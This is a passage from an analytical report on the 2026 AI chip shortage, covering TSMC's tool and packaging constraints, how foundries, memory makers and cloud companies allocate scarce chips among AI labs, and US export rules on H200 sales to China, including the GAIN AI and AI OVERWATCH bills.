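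Wei was joking, at least in part. TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026) presented the speech that way, and the executives he blamed were his guests. But Wang reported that Wei had already made a similar complaint in June, when he said that tools for advanced chips were in short supply and that the toolmakers blamed a lack of components from their own suppliers.

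For a while, TSMC's statements to investors were more reassuring. In April, Wei said he was very happy with the toolmakers' support. In July, a month after Wei's complaint, finance chief Wendell Huang said TSMC did not foresee "any bottlenecks" to its expansion plans. Wei's complaint and Huang's statement could both be true if the plans already allowed for late tools. By September, DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026) listed equipment shortages among the problems that could slow expansion, and in October Huang described tool supply as tight.

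TSMC's spending gives some independent support for this. It spent $40.6 billion in the first three quarters of 2026 ($11.1 billion, $15.7 billion and $13.8 billion). To reach even the bottom of its budget range, it would have to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, far more than in any earlier quarter that year. Spending also fell between the second and third quarters, even though TSMC was trying to expand as quickly as possible. Late deliveries would produce this pattern, but so could the timing of construction bills.

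Toolmakers' plans also point to a shortage. They are expanding production, according to Industrial Info Resources' *The Companies Building the Equipment Behind the Semiconductor Industry*, but an analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML's newly announced increase in capacity to make extreme-ultraviolet machines was for 2028. ASML is the only supplier of these machines, so that leaves little room for a surge in 2027.

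Demand for tools is likely to keep growing. SEMI, the equipment industry's trade association, forecasts that spending on tools for US fabs that use 300 mm wafers will rise from $18.1 billion in 2026 to $40.6 billion in 2029 (이, 2026, *미국, 반도체 제조 강국 복귀 가속…12인치 장비 지출 2배 이상으로 늘린다*).

Wei's explanation is therefore credible but incomplete. Toolmakers expand when they expect orders, and TSMC, their largest foundry customer, spent less in both 2023 and 2024 than it had in 2022. If TSMC had ordered more in those years, ASML and the other toolmakers would have had a reason to expand earlier. TSMC could reasonably answer that almost nobody predicted demand on this scale.

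### Getting more from existing fabs

New fabs take years to build, so TSMC is also trying to get more wafers from its existing ones, partly by converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm and sharing work between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. It is closing two old fabs that make less advanced chips and using the space to support advanced production.

Converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm leaves less capacity for Blackwell GPUs, which need the 5 nm family. TSMC's revenue gives a rough idea of how far this has gone. Multiplying total revenue by each node's share of wafer revenue suggests that 3 nm sales grew from about $9 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $15 billion in the third. Sales from the 5 nm family stayed at about $13 billion, though higher prices could be hiding a small drop in 5 nm wafers.

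Total revenue has also grown faster than TSMC expected. In January it forecast growth of close to 30% for 2026, and by October it expected about 44%. Higher prices and a shift towards more expensive chips probably explain some of the difference, but the rest suggests that supply isn't completely fixed, even within a year. TSMC might therefore meet an export order partly by making a few extra wafers, rather than taking them all from other customers. But its lines are already running at or above their official capacity, so it probably can't make many more.

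Moving to N2 offers a larger increase, because TSMC expects to more than double its N2 capacity in 2027. Phones that move to N2 free up 3 nm wafers for AI, but an accelerator designed for 3 nm can't be made on N2 until its designer adapts the chip to the new process and tests it again. AI companies will therefore benefit from N2 mainly through their next generation of chips.

### Arizona and other manufacturers

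TSMC plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, including $100 billion it added in July. Its first fab there has been in volume production since late 2024, and Wei said in January that the fab's defect rate was almost as low as in Taiwan. He said the added money would pay for perhaps four or more additional fabs, including packaging plants. He gave no firm schedule and said the timing would depend on the market.

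TSMC's Arizona fabs make the supply of chips less dependent on Taiwan, but they won't quickly relieve the shortage because they need the same scarce tools as its other fabs. If toolmakers can't increase deliveries, a machine sent to Arizona is one fewer for another site. TSMC is also considering a site in Texas and has discussed using capacity at Terafab, a chip factory planned by Elon Musk. Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any fab involved.

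Samsung and Intel are the main alternatives to TSMC for advanced chips. An analyst on TSMC's April call said that Musk's companies had recently signed deals with Samsung, and another said in July that several US companies were talking to TSMC's rivals. Wei argues that switching is slow because a designer needs two to three years to learn to use a new process fully, then another one to two years to ramp up production.

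Wei benefits from making his rivals look like a poor option, and a customer that began working with Samsung or Intel two years ago could have chips much sooner than he suggests. But his basic point is sound, because Nvidia laid out Rubin for TSMC's process and can't take the design to Intel and get the same chip next year.

The tool shortage also limits how much capacity TSMC's rivals can add. Samsung and Intel buy from many of the same suppliers, so a new machine for one of them may be one TSMC doesn't get. Most of what they add in the next two years would have to come from fabs they already have.

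Packaging is easier to move to another supplier. Without redesigning the transistors, a designer can use Intel's EMIB process for dies that TSMC has made, though the package needs new design work and testing. If packaging is the binding constraint, switching could increase the supply of accelerators sooner than a new wafer fab could. It wouldn't help a company that is short of 3 nm wafers.

### When supply could catch up

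TSMC has given dates for four additional 3 nm fabs.

| Fab | Expected start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, first new fab | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, second new fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

These are starting dates, and full output could take another one to two years. Each wafer then needs several more months to become a working accelerator, so the two fabs that open in 2027 will make only a modest difference to labs that year. Their main effect will come in 2028 and 2029, and the other two will take longer.

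Whether that closes the gap depends on how fast demand grows in the meantime. In July, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said analysts assumed that demand for 3 nm and more advanced chips was 30 to 50% above what TSMC could supply. Wei wouldn't give a figure but called the gap "very big".

Let R be demand divided by supply, and let s and d be their yearly growth rates. If supply grows faster than demand, the number of years until it catches up is

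T = ln R / ln((1 + s) / (1 + d))

These estimates assume that R is 1.4, the middle of the analysts' range, and that supply grows by 50% a year. If demand grows by 30% a year, supply catches up in about 2.3 years, towards the end of 2028. If demand grows by 40%, it takes almost five years. If demand also grows by 50%, supply never catches up.

These growth rates are assumptions, but they show why it is hard to predict when supply will catch up. Wei expects supply to be very tight in 2027 and demand to stay strong until 2029 or 2030, though he said it could dip along the way. In June he also predicted that supply and demand would eventually balance. For 3 nm wafers, 2028 looks like the earliest plausible year for the shortage to ease substantially, unless AI spending falls first. A sharp fall could end the shortage within months.

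### Projections to 2030

In January 2026, TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage each year from 2024 to 2029, roughly a nine- or tenfold increase overall. By July, Wei said the outlook was stronger than that but gave no new number.

An older projection, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), concluded that a single training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, around 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. Electricity set that limit. Chip production alone would have allowed about 9 × 10²⁹ operations, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. Epoch AI assumed that production of AI chips would grow by 30 to 100% a year, limited mainly by packaging and HBM.

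Some of those assumptions now look out of date. TSMC's packaging capacity more than doubled each year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, faster than the top of Epoch AI's range for chip production. Advanced wafers and the tools to make them have since become serious limits, along with packaging and memory. In 2024 power also looked like a tighter constraint than chips, but by 2026 chips seemed tighter. The forecast for 2030 could still be right, because power could become the limit again once more chips arrive.

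The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gave data and energy as examples of bottlenecks that could slow AI progress before 2030. The evidence from TSMC is a good reason to add chip production to that list.

Total AI compute has grown much faster than the number of wafers, because newer chips do more calculations and AI has taken a larger share of production. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's stock of AI compute had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would grow from the equivalent of 20 million H100s at the end of 2025 to nearly 8 billion by the end of 2030.

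Compute seems unlikely to grow 3.3-fold a year on TSMC's January forecast. If accelerator revenue grows by 57% a year, each dollar paid to TSMC would have to buy about 2.1 times as much compute as the year before. New process nodes deliver far less than that. TSMC says A14, which is due to follow N2 in 2028, will be 10 to 15% faster at the same power and fit nearly 20% more circuitry into the same area. Better chip designs and less precise arithmetic can add a lot more, but they would have to do so every year.

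AI's share of TSMC's output can't rise forever either. Accelerators brought in just under a fifth of TSMC's revenue in 2025. TSMC's January forecasts imply they will bring in nearly half in 2029, when fewer phone and PC wafers will be left to replace with AI chips. Total AI compute will probably still grow very quickly through 2030, but more slowly than 3.3-fold a year unless TSMC expands well beyond its January plans or chip designs improve unusually fast.

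## Who decides which companies get the scarce chips?

While supply is short, private companies make most of the decisions about who gets chips. TSMC and the memory makers divide their capacity among chip designers such as Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD. The designers and cloud companies then divide the finished chips among their customers, including the AI labs. Few of these companies publish their allocation rules, so the evidence comes mostly from remarks to investors and unnamed sources in the supply chain.

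### How TSMC chooses among designers

TSMC's official position, as Wei put it on the company's April 2026 call, is that it does not "pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". In July he added that TSMC works with customers to keep CPUs, GPUs and custom accelerators in the right ratio. An AI server needs CPUs as well as accelerators, so giving every spare wafer to GPUs would leave some GPUs without a server to run in.

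That ratio helps TSMC decide how many chips of each type to make, but not which companies get them. Timing probably matters most for that. A designer that shares its plans years ahead gets a place in TSMC's capacity plan, while a late one has to hope another company gives up wafers. According to TrendForce's *Broadcom Reportedly Flags TSMC Capacity as 2026 Bottleneck* (2026), Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the company had already secured advanced wafers, HBM and substrates for 2026 to 2028. Booking all three together makes sense because wafers are of little use without the memory to go with them. The practice is also fairly new. Natarajan Ramachandran, a Broadcom product director, said that a few years earlier he would have called TSMC's capacity effectively unlimited.

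A customer can strengthen its booking by prepaying or by guaranteeing to pay for capacity it doesn't use, because a customer with money at stake is less likely to cancel. These commitments favour a company as rich as Nvidia over a start-up with a better chip design.

A long relationship with TSMC also seems to help. In *TSMC’s 3nm Chip Capacity Has Become So Constrained*, Zuhair relays a report by the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes that only long-term, "loyal" customers were getting priority for 3 nm wafers. Zuhair adds that chip designers risk damaging their relationship with TSMC if they move to another foundry.

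This seems to contradict Wei, but both accounts could be partly right. If TSMC simply honoured the earliest and most reliable forecasts, its long-standing customers would benefit without any favouritism. The evidence that TSMC punishes customers for leaving is weaker. In April, analysts asked Wei about Tesla, which had signed a deal with Samsung, and about an Nvidia chip that Samsung makes. Wei said Tesla was still a customer and that TSMC was already working on the next generation of the Nvidia chip. He would be unlikely to tell investors if TSMC were punishing customers, but the company has an obvious reason to win that business back.

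TSMC also adjusts its allocations during the year. In September 2026, Chen reported that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity, but that Amazon's Annapurna Labs had obtained more 3 nm wafers after submitting more AI chip designs for production. So a smaller customer can get more capacity if it has a finished design and the backing of a large company.

### Why TSMC doesn't just raise prices

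TSMC doesn't raise prices enough to bring demand down to the level of supply. Wei said in April that the company avoids dramatic price changes because it sees its customers as partners who have to succeed in their own markets.

Self-interest could lead to the same policy. Because switching foundries is slow, a designer would have to pay a sudden price rise for this generation of chips, but it might take the next one to Samsung or Intel. TSMC is also highly profitable under this policy, with a gross margin of 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with its long-term target of at least 56%.

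A large price rise would also affect some customers far more than others. If TSMC charged four times the $18,500 that Epoch AI estimates for a 4 nm wafer, the extra $55,500 would add about $2,600 to the cost of each of the 21 accelerators on it. Nvidia could probably pass that increase on, since a top accelerator sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

Phone makers would find the same price rise much harder to absorb. For a phone processor of 100 mm² (an assumed size), the earlier formula gives about 610 dies per wafer, or 520 working chips at an 85% yield. The price rise would add about $107 to each phone. Wei's claim that customers couldn't survive a fourfold or fivefold increase is therefore more convincing for phone makers than for AI companies. If TSMC let prices rise until the shortage disappeared, many of its wafers would probably move from phones to AI.

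TSMC charges less than AI companies would pay, so chip designers compete for places in its production plan by other means, such as booking earlier and making larger commitments. TSMC may be growing more willing to use the bargaining power this gives it. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who thought the company had become increasingly explicit about that power on its October earnings call.

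### Who has booked the packaging lines?

The most detailed figures for individual customers are for CoWoS packaging. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a DigiTimes report that Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers of CoWoS capacity for 2026. That was more than half of the total, with Broadcom and AMD next. These figures come from supply-chain reports, not from TSMC.

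The figures for Nvidia's bookings look plausible. If TSMC's packaging capacity grows steadily from about 70,000 wafers a month at the start of 2026 to 130,000 at the end, it can package about 1.2 million over the year. Nvidia's bookings would take 67 to 71% of that, or less if outside firms do some of the booked work. Even at the low end of that range, Nvidia booked more packaging for 2026 than Epoch AI thinks the whole world had in 2025.

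Bookings can still change. The DigiTimes figures left out any orders of the H200, an older Nvidia GPU, for the Chinese market. Nvidia might also take less than it reserved if its memory arrives late.

Nvidia's share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging may shrink in 2027. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD to use more CoWoS because AI agents are increasing demand for processors. Nvidia could still make more chips with a smaller share. If its share fell from 65% to 55% while total capacity grew by half, it would get about 27% more packaging than before.

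### How memory makers divide their output

Price matters more in memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron can make ordinary DRAM instead of HBM, so an accelerator designer has to outbid phone, PC and server makers as well as other accelerator designers.

Memory suppliers also differ in quality. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that Nvidia wanted HBM4 to run at about 11 gigabits per second on each connection. SK Hynix and Samsung were getting closer to that speed, while Micron was behind, so Nvidia had fewer than three real options. A chip designer that could accept slower memory might be able to use chips that Nvidia would turn down.

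AI companies' demand for HBM also competes with their own demand for ordinary memory. Nvidia's Vera CPU comes with 1,536 GB of ordinary memory, three times as much as its predecessor. If memory makers moved too much capacity to HBM, Nvidia could have enough memory for its GPUs but too little for the servers around them.

### How the finished chips reach buyers

Nvidia has never published a formula for dividing its GPUs among buyers. On an earnings call in February 2024, Jensen Huang said Nvidia tried to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to data centres that weren't ready. TSMC inspects data centres for a similar reason. On TSMC's July 2026 call, Wei said the company wanted to make sure its chips didn't end up in storage.

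Supplying companies whose data centres are ready first gets more chips running sooner, but a company can lose its place in the queue if its data centre is late. This rule probably favours large cloud companies, which have many sites and can send a delivery to whichever is finished.

However, Nvidia may have a commercial reason to keep smaller clouds such as CoreWeave well supplied. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among its biggest customers, but they design chips that compete with its GPUs, while the smaller clouds have no chips of their own to offer. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this affects deliveries. Nvidia also decides which products to make with its share of TSMC's capacity, which matters a great deal for sales to China.

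Google has a more obvious conflict of interest. It needs TPUs for its own products and for Google DeepMind, but it also rents them to DeepMind's competitors. Chiam and colleagues attribute the large increase in TPU production in 2026 to Google's own needs and to demand from Anthropic and others. Renting a TPU to Anthropic brings in revenue, while keeping it could help Google build a better model. Labs sign long contracts partly because they settle that choice in advance.

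Cloud companies generally serve customers with reserved capacity before those who rent by the hour. A small lab or university without a reservation is therefore likely to notice a shortage before OpenAI does, through higher rental prices or a message that no chips are available.

These contracts also influence TSMC, although the labs have no say in its decisions. Chiam and colleagues say TSMC gives AI chips priority over consumer electronics partly because the large labs have committed to buying compute for years ahead. When a lab signs a five-year contract with a cloud company, that company's chip orders look safer, and the chip designer can give TSMC a more convincing forecast.

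### What this means for xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI

A lab's exposure to a shortage depends on how many chip designers it relies on. Let sᵢ be the share of a lab's planned new compute that comes from designer i, and fᵢ the fraction of that designer's deliveries that fail to arrive. The lab loses

L = Σ sᵢfᵢ

of its planned new compute. Suppose Nvidia delivers 20% less than planned and cuts every customer equally. A lab that uses only Nvidia loses 20% of its new compute, while one that gets 40% from Nvidia and the rest from Google and Amazon loses 8%. But if TSMC has a problem that cuts all three designers' deliveries by 20%, both labs lose 20%. Using several designers protects a lab from one company's decisions, but much less from a general shortage.

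xAI has the most concentrated supply of the three labs, because its Colossus data centres run on Nvidia GPUs. If Nvidia put it further back in the queue, it would have no other large source of chips to turn to. On the other hand, it controls the chips it has already installed, and no cloud company can give them to someone else. It even has some to spare, which it rents to Anthropic. Chips can therefore move between labs after Nvidia has delivered them, with price deciding who gets them.

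Anthropic has spread its supply more widely, across Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. In October 2025 it announced a deal with Google for access to up to a million TPUs. Chiam and colleagues note that Trainium and TPUs both use Intel's EMIB packaging to some extent, so a CoWoS shortage may affect them less than it affects Nvidia. Both chips still need 3 nm wafers and HBM.

Anthropic's use of several types of chips and suppliers has drawbacks. Engineers have to adapt and test software for each type of chip, and a lab can't quickly move a large training run from GPUs to TPUs. Two of Anthropic's suppliers, Google and xAI, are also direct competitors. xAI would lose a lot of revenue by ending its rental deal, but a competitor might still decide at renewal that it needs the chips itself.

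OpenAI is somewhere in between. It has relied mostly on Nvidia GPUs in other companies' data centres, but in October 2025 it agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several years. It also has Jalapeño, a chip it designed with Broadcom, and using it to handle user requests could free Nvidia GPUs for training.

OpenAI probably benefits from Broadcom's early bookings, which a first-time chip designer would have struggled to get on its own. But Broadcom also helps make Google's TPUs. If the two customers together want more chips than Broadcom has wafers for, Broadcom has to choose between them or persuade TSMC to give it more wafers. OpenAI's own chip makes it less dependent on Nvidia but more dependent on Broadcom, and all of these chips depend heavily on TSMC.

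### Who loses wafers when an AI order grows?

TSMC can give one AI company more wafers by taking them either from another AI company or from phone chips. Besides the 25% shift described earlier, Chiam and colleagues also calculated the effect of moving only 5% of the year's 437,000 smartphone N3 wafers to AI.

| Share of phone wafers moved to AI | Wafers moved | Extra Rubin GPUs | or extra TPU v7s |
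|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21,850 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | 109,250 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

The 25% row gives about 13.7 TPUs per wafer but only 6.4 Rubins, the low figure noted earlier. The 5% row seems to give fewer Rubins per wafer, probably because SemiAnalysis rounded the number of chips.

The TPU figure is fairly close to the simple die count's estimate of 15 two-die accelerators per wafer at low yields, but the Rubin figure is far below it. A wafer fits about 62 dies of 800 mm², so at 6.4 Rubins per wafer, each Rubin uses the silicon of nearly ten such dies, including those that fail. Its two main dies would account for only about three of those ten at a 70% yield, or about four at 50%.

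The supporting 3 nm chips, including the CPUs, switches and chips for optical links, probably explain much of the rest. SemiAnalysis may also have left out wafers that TSMC would start too late in 2026 to become finished chips that year. Even so, ten dies' worth of silicon is a lot for one GPU, so the 6.4 is best treated as a rough figure.

At SemiAnalysis's rates, an order for a million TPU v7s, about the size of Anthropic's deal with Google, would need roughly 73,000 wafers. Taking them all from phone makers would cut those companies' N3 supply for the year by a sixth, or about 38 million processors of the size assumed earlier. If TSMC took them all from Nvidia instead, it would make about 470,000 fewer Rubins. TSMC would make the same number of TPUs either way, but other AI companies would get fewer chips only if the wafers came from Nvidia.

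Phone makers may give up some wafers with little resistance. As of March 2026, they had placed orders expecting phone sales to grow slightly, but Chiam and colleagues already saw signs of a fall of more than 10%, mainly because AI companies' demand for memory had raised memory prices and made phones more expensive. If phone makers cut their N3 orders by 12%, TSMC would have about 52,000 wafers free for AI chips, enough for around 340,000 Rubins or 720,000 TPUs.

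The fall in total phone sales probably frees fewer wafers than its size suggests, because N3 chips mostly go into expensive phones. In April, Wei said that higher memory prices had softened the phone and PC markets but that high-end smartphones were still doing better.

TSMC's sales don't show phone makers losing out on a large scale either. Its figures, including those for the third quarter in the transcript 张 published, imply that smartphone revenue rose from about $9.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $9.8 billion in the third. Revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose from about $22 billion to $32 billion. Since phone revenue didn't fall, most of the growth in high-performance computing must have come from extra output, higher prices or more expensive chips. But phone makers were moving to costlier 2 nm chips and preparing for autumn models, so they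 could have been buying fewer N3 wafers even as their total spending rose.

TSMC will also have fewer phone wafers to shift to AI over time. SemiAnalysis forecasts that phones and other non-AI products will get only 14% of N3 output in 2027. Once those wafers have gone to AI, TSMC can fill a larger order from one AI company only by adding capacity or by giving another AI company fewer wafers.

If 3 nm wafers are the bottleneck when an AI order grows, phone makers can absorb part of the loss. But accelerators already use nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, so if packaging is the bottleneck, nearly all of the loss falls on other AI buyers unless Intel or another packaging firm has spare capacity.

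## What can the US government decide about where chips go?

The US government can allow a chip sale to a foreign buyer, attach conditions to it or forbid it, but it does not assign wafers, memory or packaging to anyone. If it forbids a sale, Nvidia still decides what to make instead and whom to sell it to, and TSMC still decides how much capacity Nvidia gets. Refusing an export licence may therefore free some supply, but it doesn't give any American lab a right to that supply.

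A company with an export licence can still ship fewer chips than the licence allows, or none, and the buyer's government can turn chips away at customs.

### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods that need a licence to be exported to certain destinations. The main test for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200, a GPU one generation older than Blackwell, does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China, and some weaker chips do too.

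The exporter's application describes the chip, the quantity, the buyer and the final user. BIS reviews it with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the case is exceptional. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application on its merits, though they can still refuse.

US law reaches these chips even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan. American export rules apply to anything leaving the United States, wherever it was made. For goods that never enter the country, BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule, which it extended to advanced AI chips in October 2022. The rule covers a foreign-made chip above the performance limits if the chip is a direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the plant that made it depends on equipment that is itself such a product. TSMC's fabs use machines from Applied Materials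 and Lam Research, so the rule covers practically every advanced accelerator, including those shipped directly from Taiwan to China.

TSMC has good reason to obey, because it can't run its fabs without American tools and parts. When Washington applied a similar rule to Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped supplying the company, which had been one of its largest customers.

The Biden administration tried to extend this system to most of the world. Its AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, put countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely barred from buying them. Most other countries could import the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced GPUs each through 2027, with more for buyers that won special approval. American cloud companies with a worldwide authorisation had to keep at least half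 of their AI compute in the United States. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Older licence requirements still cover many countries, including the Gulf states, but there are no general national quotas.

### The January 2026 rule for China

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in a press release from the bureau that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

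The rule moves some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well inside both limits, while the MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, only just qualifies. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000 and does not qualify.

To get the easier review, an exporter must make several promises and back them with data. Two protect American supply. The exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the product, and that it will not fill the Chinese order if doing so would delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States for use there. That includes orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, so Nvidia has to consider orders for Blackwell and Rubin as well as the H200.

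The exporter must also certify that making the chips for China will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or more advanced chips for American users. This includes chips designed by other companies, so an H200 order that took TSMC capacity from Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium could violate the certification even if it delayed no Nvidia orders.

A third condition caps exports of a chip to China and Macau at half of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States since that chip went on sale there. The rule measures both amounts in total processing power, which for a single model is the same as counting chips. China could therefore get at most a third of the two countries' combined supply of that model. Other conditions deal with security, such as keeping military users from reaching the chips over the internet.

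Every shipment must also go through an independent American laboratory in the United States, which checks that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application. The lab can do this by testing a sample from each batch. Chips going directly from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. An H200 bound for China must therefore go from Taiwan to the United States first to qualify for the easier review.

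Bringing the chips into the US for testing also helps the government collect its 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but Trump imposed a 25% import tariff on the H200 and MI325X the day after BIS issued the rule. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), suggests that the testing step may be a way around the ban on export taxes. At the reported Chinese price of $27,000 per chip, the tariff would be $6,750. The government therefore earns money from sales it is supposed to refuse if they hurt American buyers.

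### How many H200s could the cap allow?

Nvidia doesn't publish its H200 sales, so outsiders have to estimate the cap. The think tank Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) starts from Epoch AI's figure of 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2025. It assumes that about half were H200s and that 75% of those went into American data centres. Half of that number could go to China:

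4.3 million × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 806,000

The think tank's own figure is 787,500, apparently because it rounded H200 sales down to 2.1 million. Its upper limit for the H200 and MI325X combined is about one million.

CNAS arrives at 850,000 H200s by assuming that Nvidia sold 2 million and that 85% went to American customers. That share seems more reasonable than 75%, which is roughly the United States' share of all the world's AI compute, including China's. Nvidia couldn't legally sell H200s to China before the rule, so China should be left out of the total, which raises the American share to about 85%.

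The estimate depends just as much on the share of H200s in the 4.3 million, which is little more than a guess. The first calculation assumes 50%, but it would give 645,000 chips at 40% and 968,000 at 60%. A fair central estimate is 0.8 to 0.9 million, though only Nvidia can calculate the actual number.

The cap is unlikely to rise much, because American customers have moved on to newer chips. The Institute for Progress cites sales of only 23,000 H100s and H200s outside China in the last quarter of 2025. Even if all of them were H200s and 85% went to American data centres, they would have raised the cap by fewer than 10,000 chips.

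However, each chip model has its own cap. CNAS estimates that China could buy the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if BIS licensed every chip that newly qualifies, including the H100. CNAS thinks this is unlikely, because the government would want to license the chips it collects the tariff on.

The cap limits how much computing power China gets but does little to protect American supply, because it depends on Nvidia's past sales rather than TSMC's current capacity. Nvidia could stay under the cap even if every H200 for China took the place of a Blackwell for an American customer. Only the two supply certificates could prevent that substitution.

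### What the rule leaves undefined

The Institute for Progress notes that BIS gives no method for deciding whether an export diverts supply. Nobody can directly observe what TSMC would have made without a given Chinese order. Nvidia can only partly know whether what it certifies is true, because it knows its own orders but not what Apple, AMD or Broadcom would have done with the capacity.

The rule requires exporters to take "normal lead times" into account but doesn't define them. Suppose a Chinese order lengthens an American customer's wait for GPUs from 40 weeks to 44. If Nvidia's normal lead time is 45 weeks, the company could argue that a 44-week wait isn't a delay. This matters most in a long shortage, when very long waits start to look normal.

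It is also unclear which inputs the second certificate protects. It mentions foundry capacity, which plausibly includes TSMC's packaging lines. Memory is harder to include under that term, because SK Hynix and Micron are not foundries. If the certificate does not cover HBM, an exporter could satisfy it while taking memory needed for an American accelerator.

In other respects the wording is very broad. The Institute for Progress points out that "advanced-node" chips include phone processors, gaming GPUs and server CPUs. Read literally, the rule could forbid an export that delayed some phone chips for American users and had no effect on AI. But it doesn't protect buyers in allied countries, or an American company's orders for data centres abroad, unless perhaps those centres serve users in the United States.

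CNAS doubts that any exporter could credibly make these promises while TSMC and the memory makers are sold out. That is probably right for newly made chips if BIS reads the rule strictly. But selling chips already in a warehouse takes no new foundry capacity, so BIS mainly has to find out whether an American customer wants them, though the rule doesn't specify at what price.

The Institute for Progress proposes that BIS ask exporters for their prices, order backlogs and two years of delivery times. It also wants BIS to question TSMC and the memory makers, since they know more about competing demand. If an exporter can't supply the information, the Institute suggests that BIS consider counting that against the application. These changes would make the certificates much more meaningful, though BIS would still have to estimate what each supplier would otherwise have done.

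BIS says it will routinely check the certificates, using whatever methods it thinks appropriate. But officials have a lot of freedom to be lenient. An application without the certificates goes back to a presumption of denial, which is not an absolute ban. CNAS describes the rule as a statement of current policy because the administration could change it or approve exports above the cap. Some members of Congress wanted firmer limits in law.

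### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act's right of first refusal would have applied to advanced chips bound for China and other countries under US arms embargoes. In the stand-alone version, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a seller would first publish a notice offering the chips to American buyers. Those buyers would have at least 15 business days to request some or all of the chips. A buyer that made a request would get preference if it took real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days.

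Even if no American wanted the chips, the bill would require the seller to certify that it had no backlog of American requests for that chip or for a comparable one made with similar processes or supplies. The seller would also have to certify that it didn't foresee the export causing such a backlog, or cutting production capacity for American buyers, in the next 12 months. Finally, it would have to certify that it wasn't offering foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones. BIS would have to deny any application without these certifications.

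The backlog test would probably matter more than the right of first refusal. The H200 and Blackwell both use TSMC's 4 nm processes, so late Blackwell orders could block H200 exports even if no American customer wanted an H200. The bill sets no minimum backlog, so on a literal reading, one American company with an overdue order for a few GPUs could hold up the sale of 100,000 chips to China. GAIN could therefore work much like a ban during a severe shortage.

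Under the bill, Nvidia, not government officials, would have chosen which American buyer got the chips if, for example, OpenAI's cloud provider and a bank both asked for them. The buyer would not have had to be an AI company or use the chips in the United States. A lab that rents its compute would have benefited only if its cloud provider bought the chips and rented them to it.

The Senate passed GAIN on 9 October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Nvidia then led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that got it removed from the final package, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The stand-alone bill has been in committee since November 2025, according to Congress Docket's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025).

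Some of GAIN's ideas survived in the January rule. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a press release from the office of Senator Jim Banks, GAIN's Republican sponsor, says the rule adopted GAIN's core principles. The rule does include the certificate about American orders, but it has no right of first refusal or public notice, so an American company may never learn that Nvidia is about to export chips it would have bought.

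### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved one version of the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, a week after BIS issued its rule. That version would let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips to adversary countries, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren introduced a Senate version in April. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would require BIS to send Congress each proposed licence for an advanced AI chip at least 30 days before approving it. BIS would also have to certify that the export would not reduce the availability of such chips to Americans, explicitly including major components such as HBM, and give Congress the analysis behind that conclusion. Under the January rule, by contrast, the exporter makes the promise and BIS checks it.

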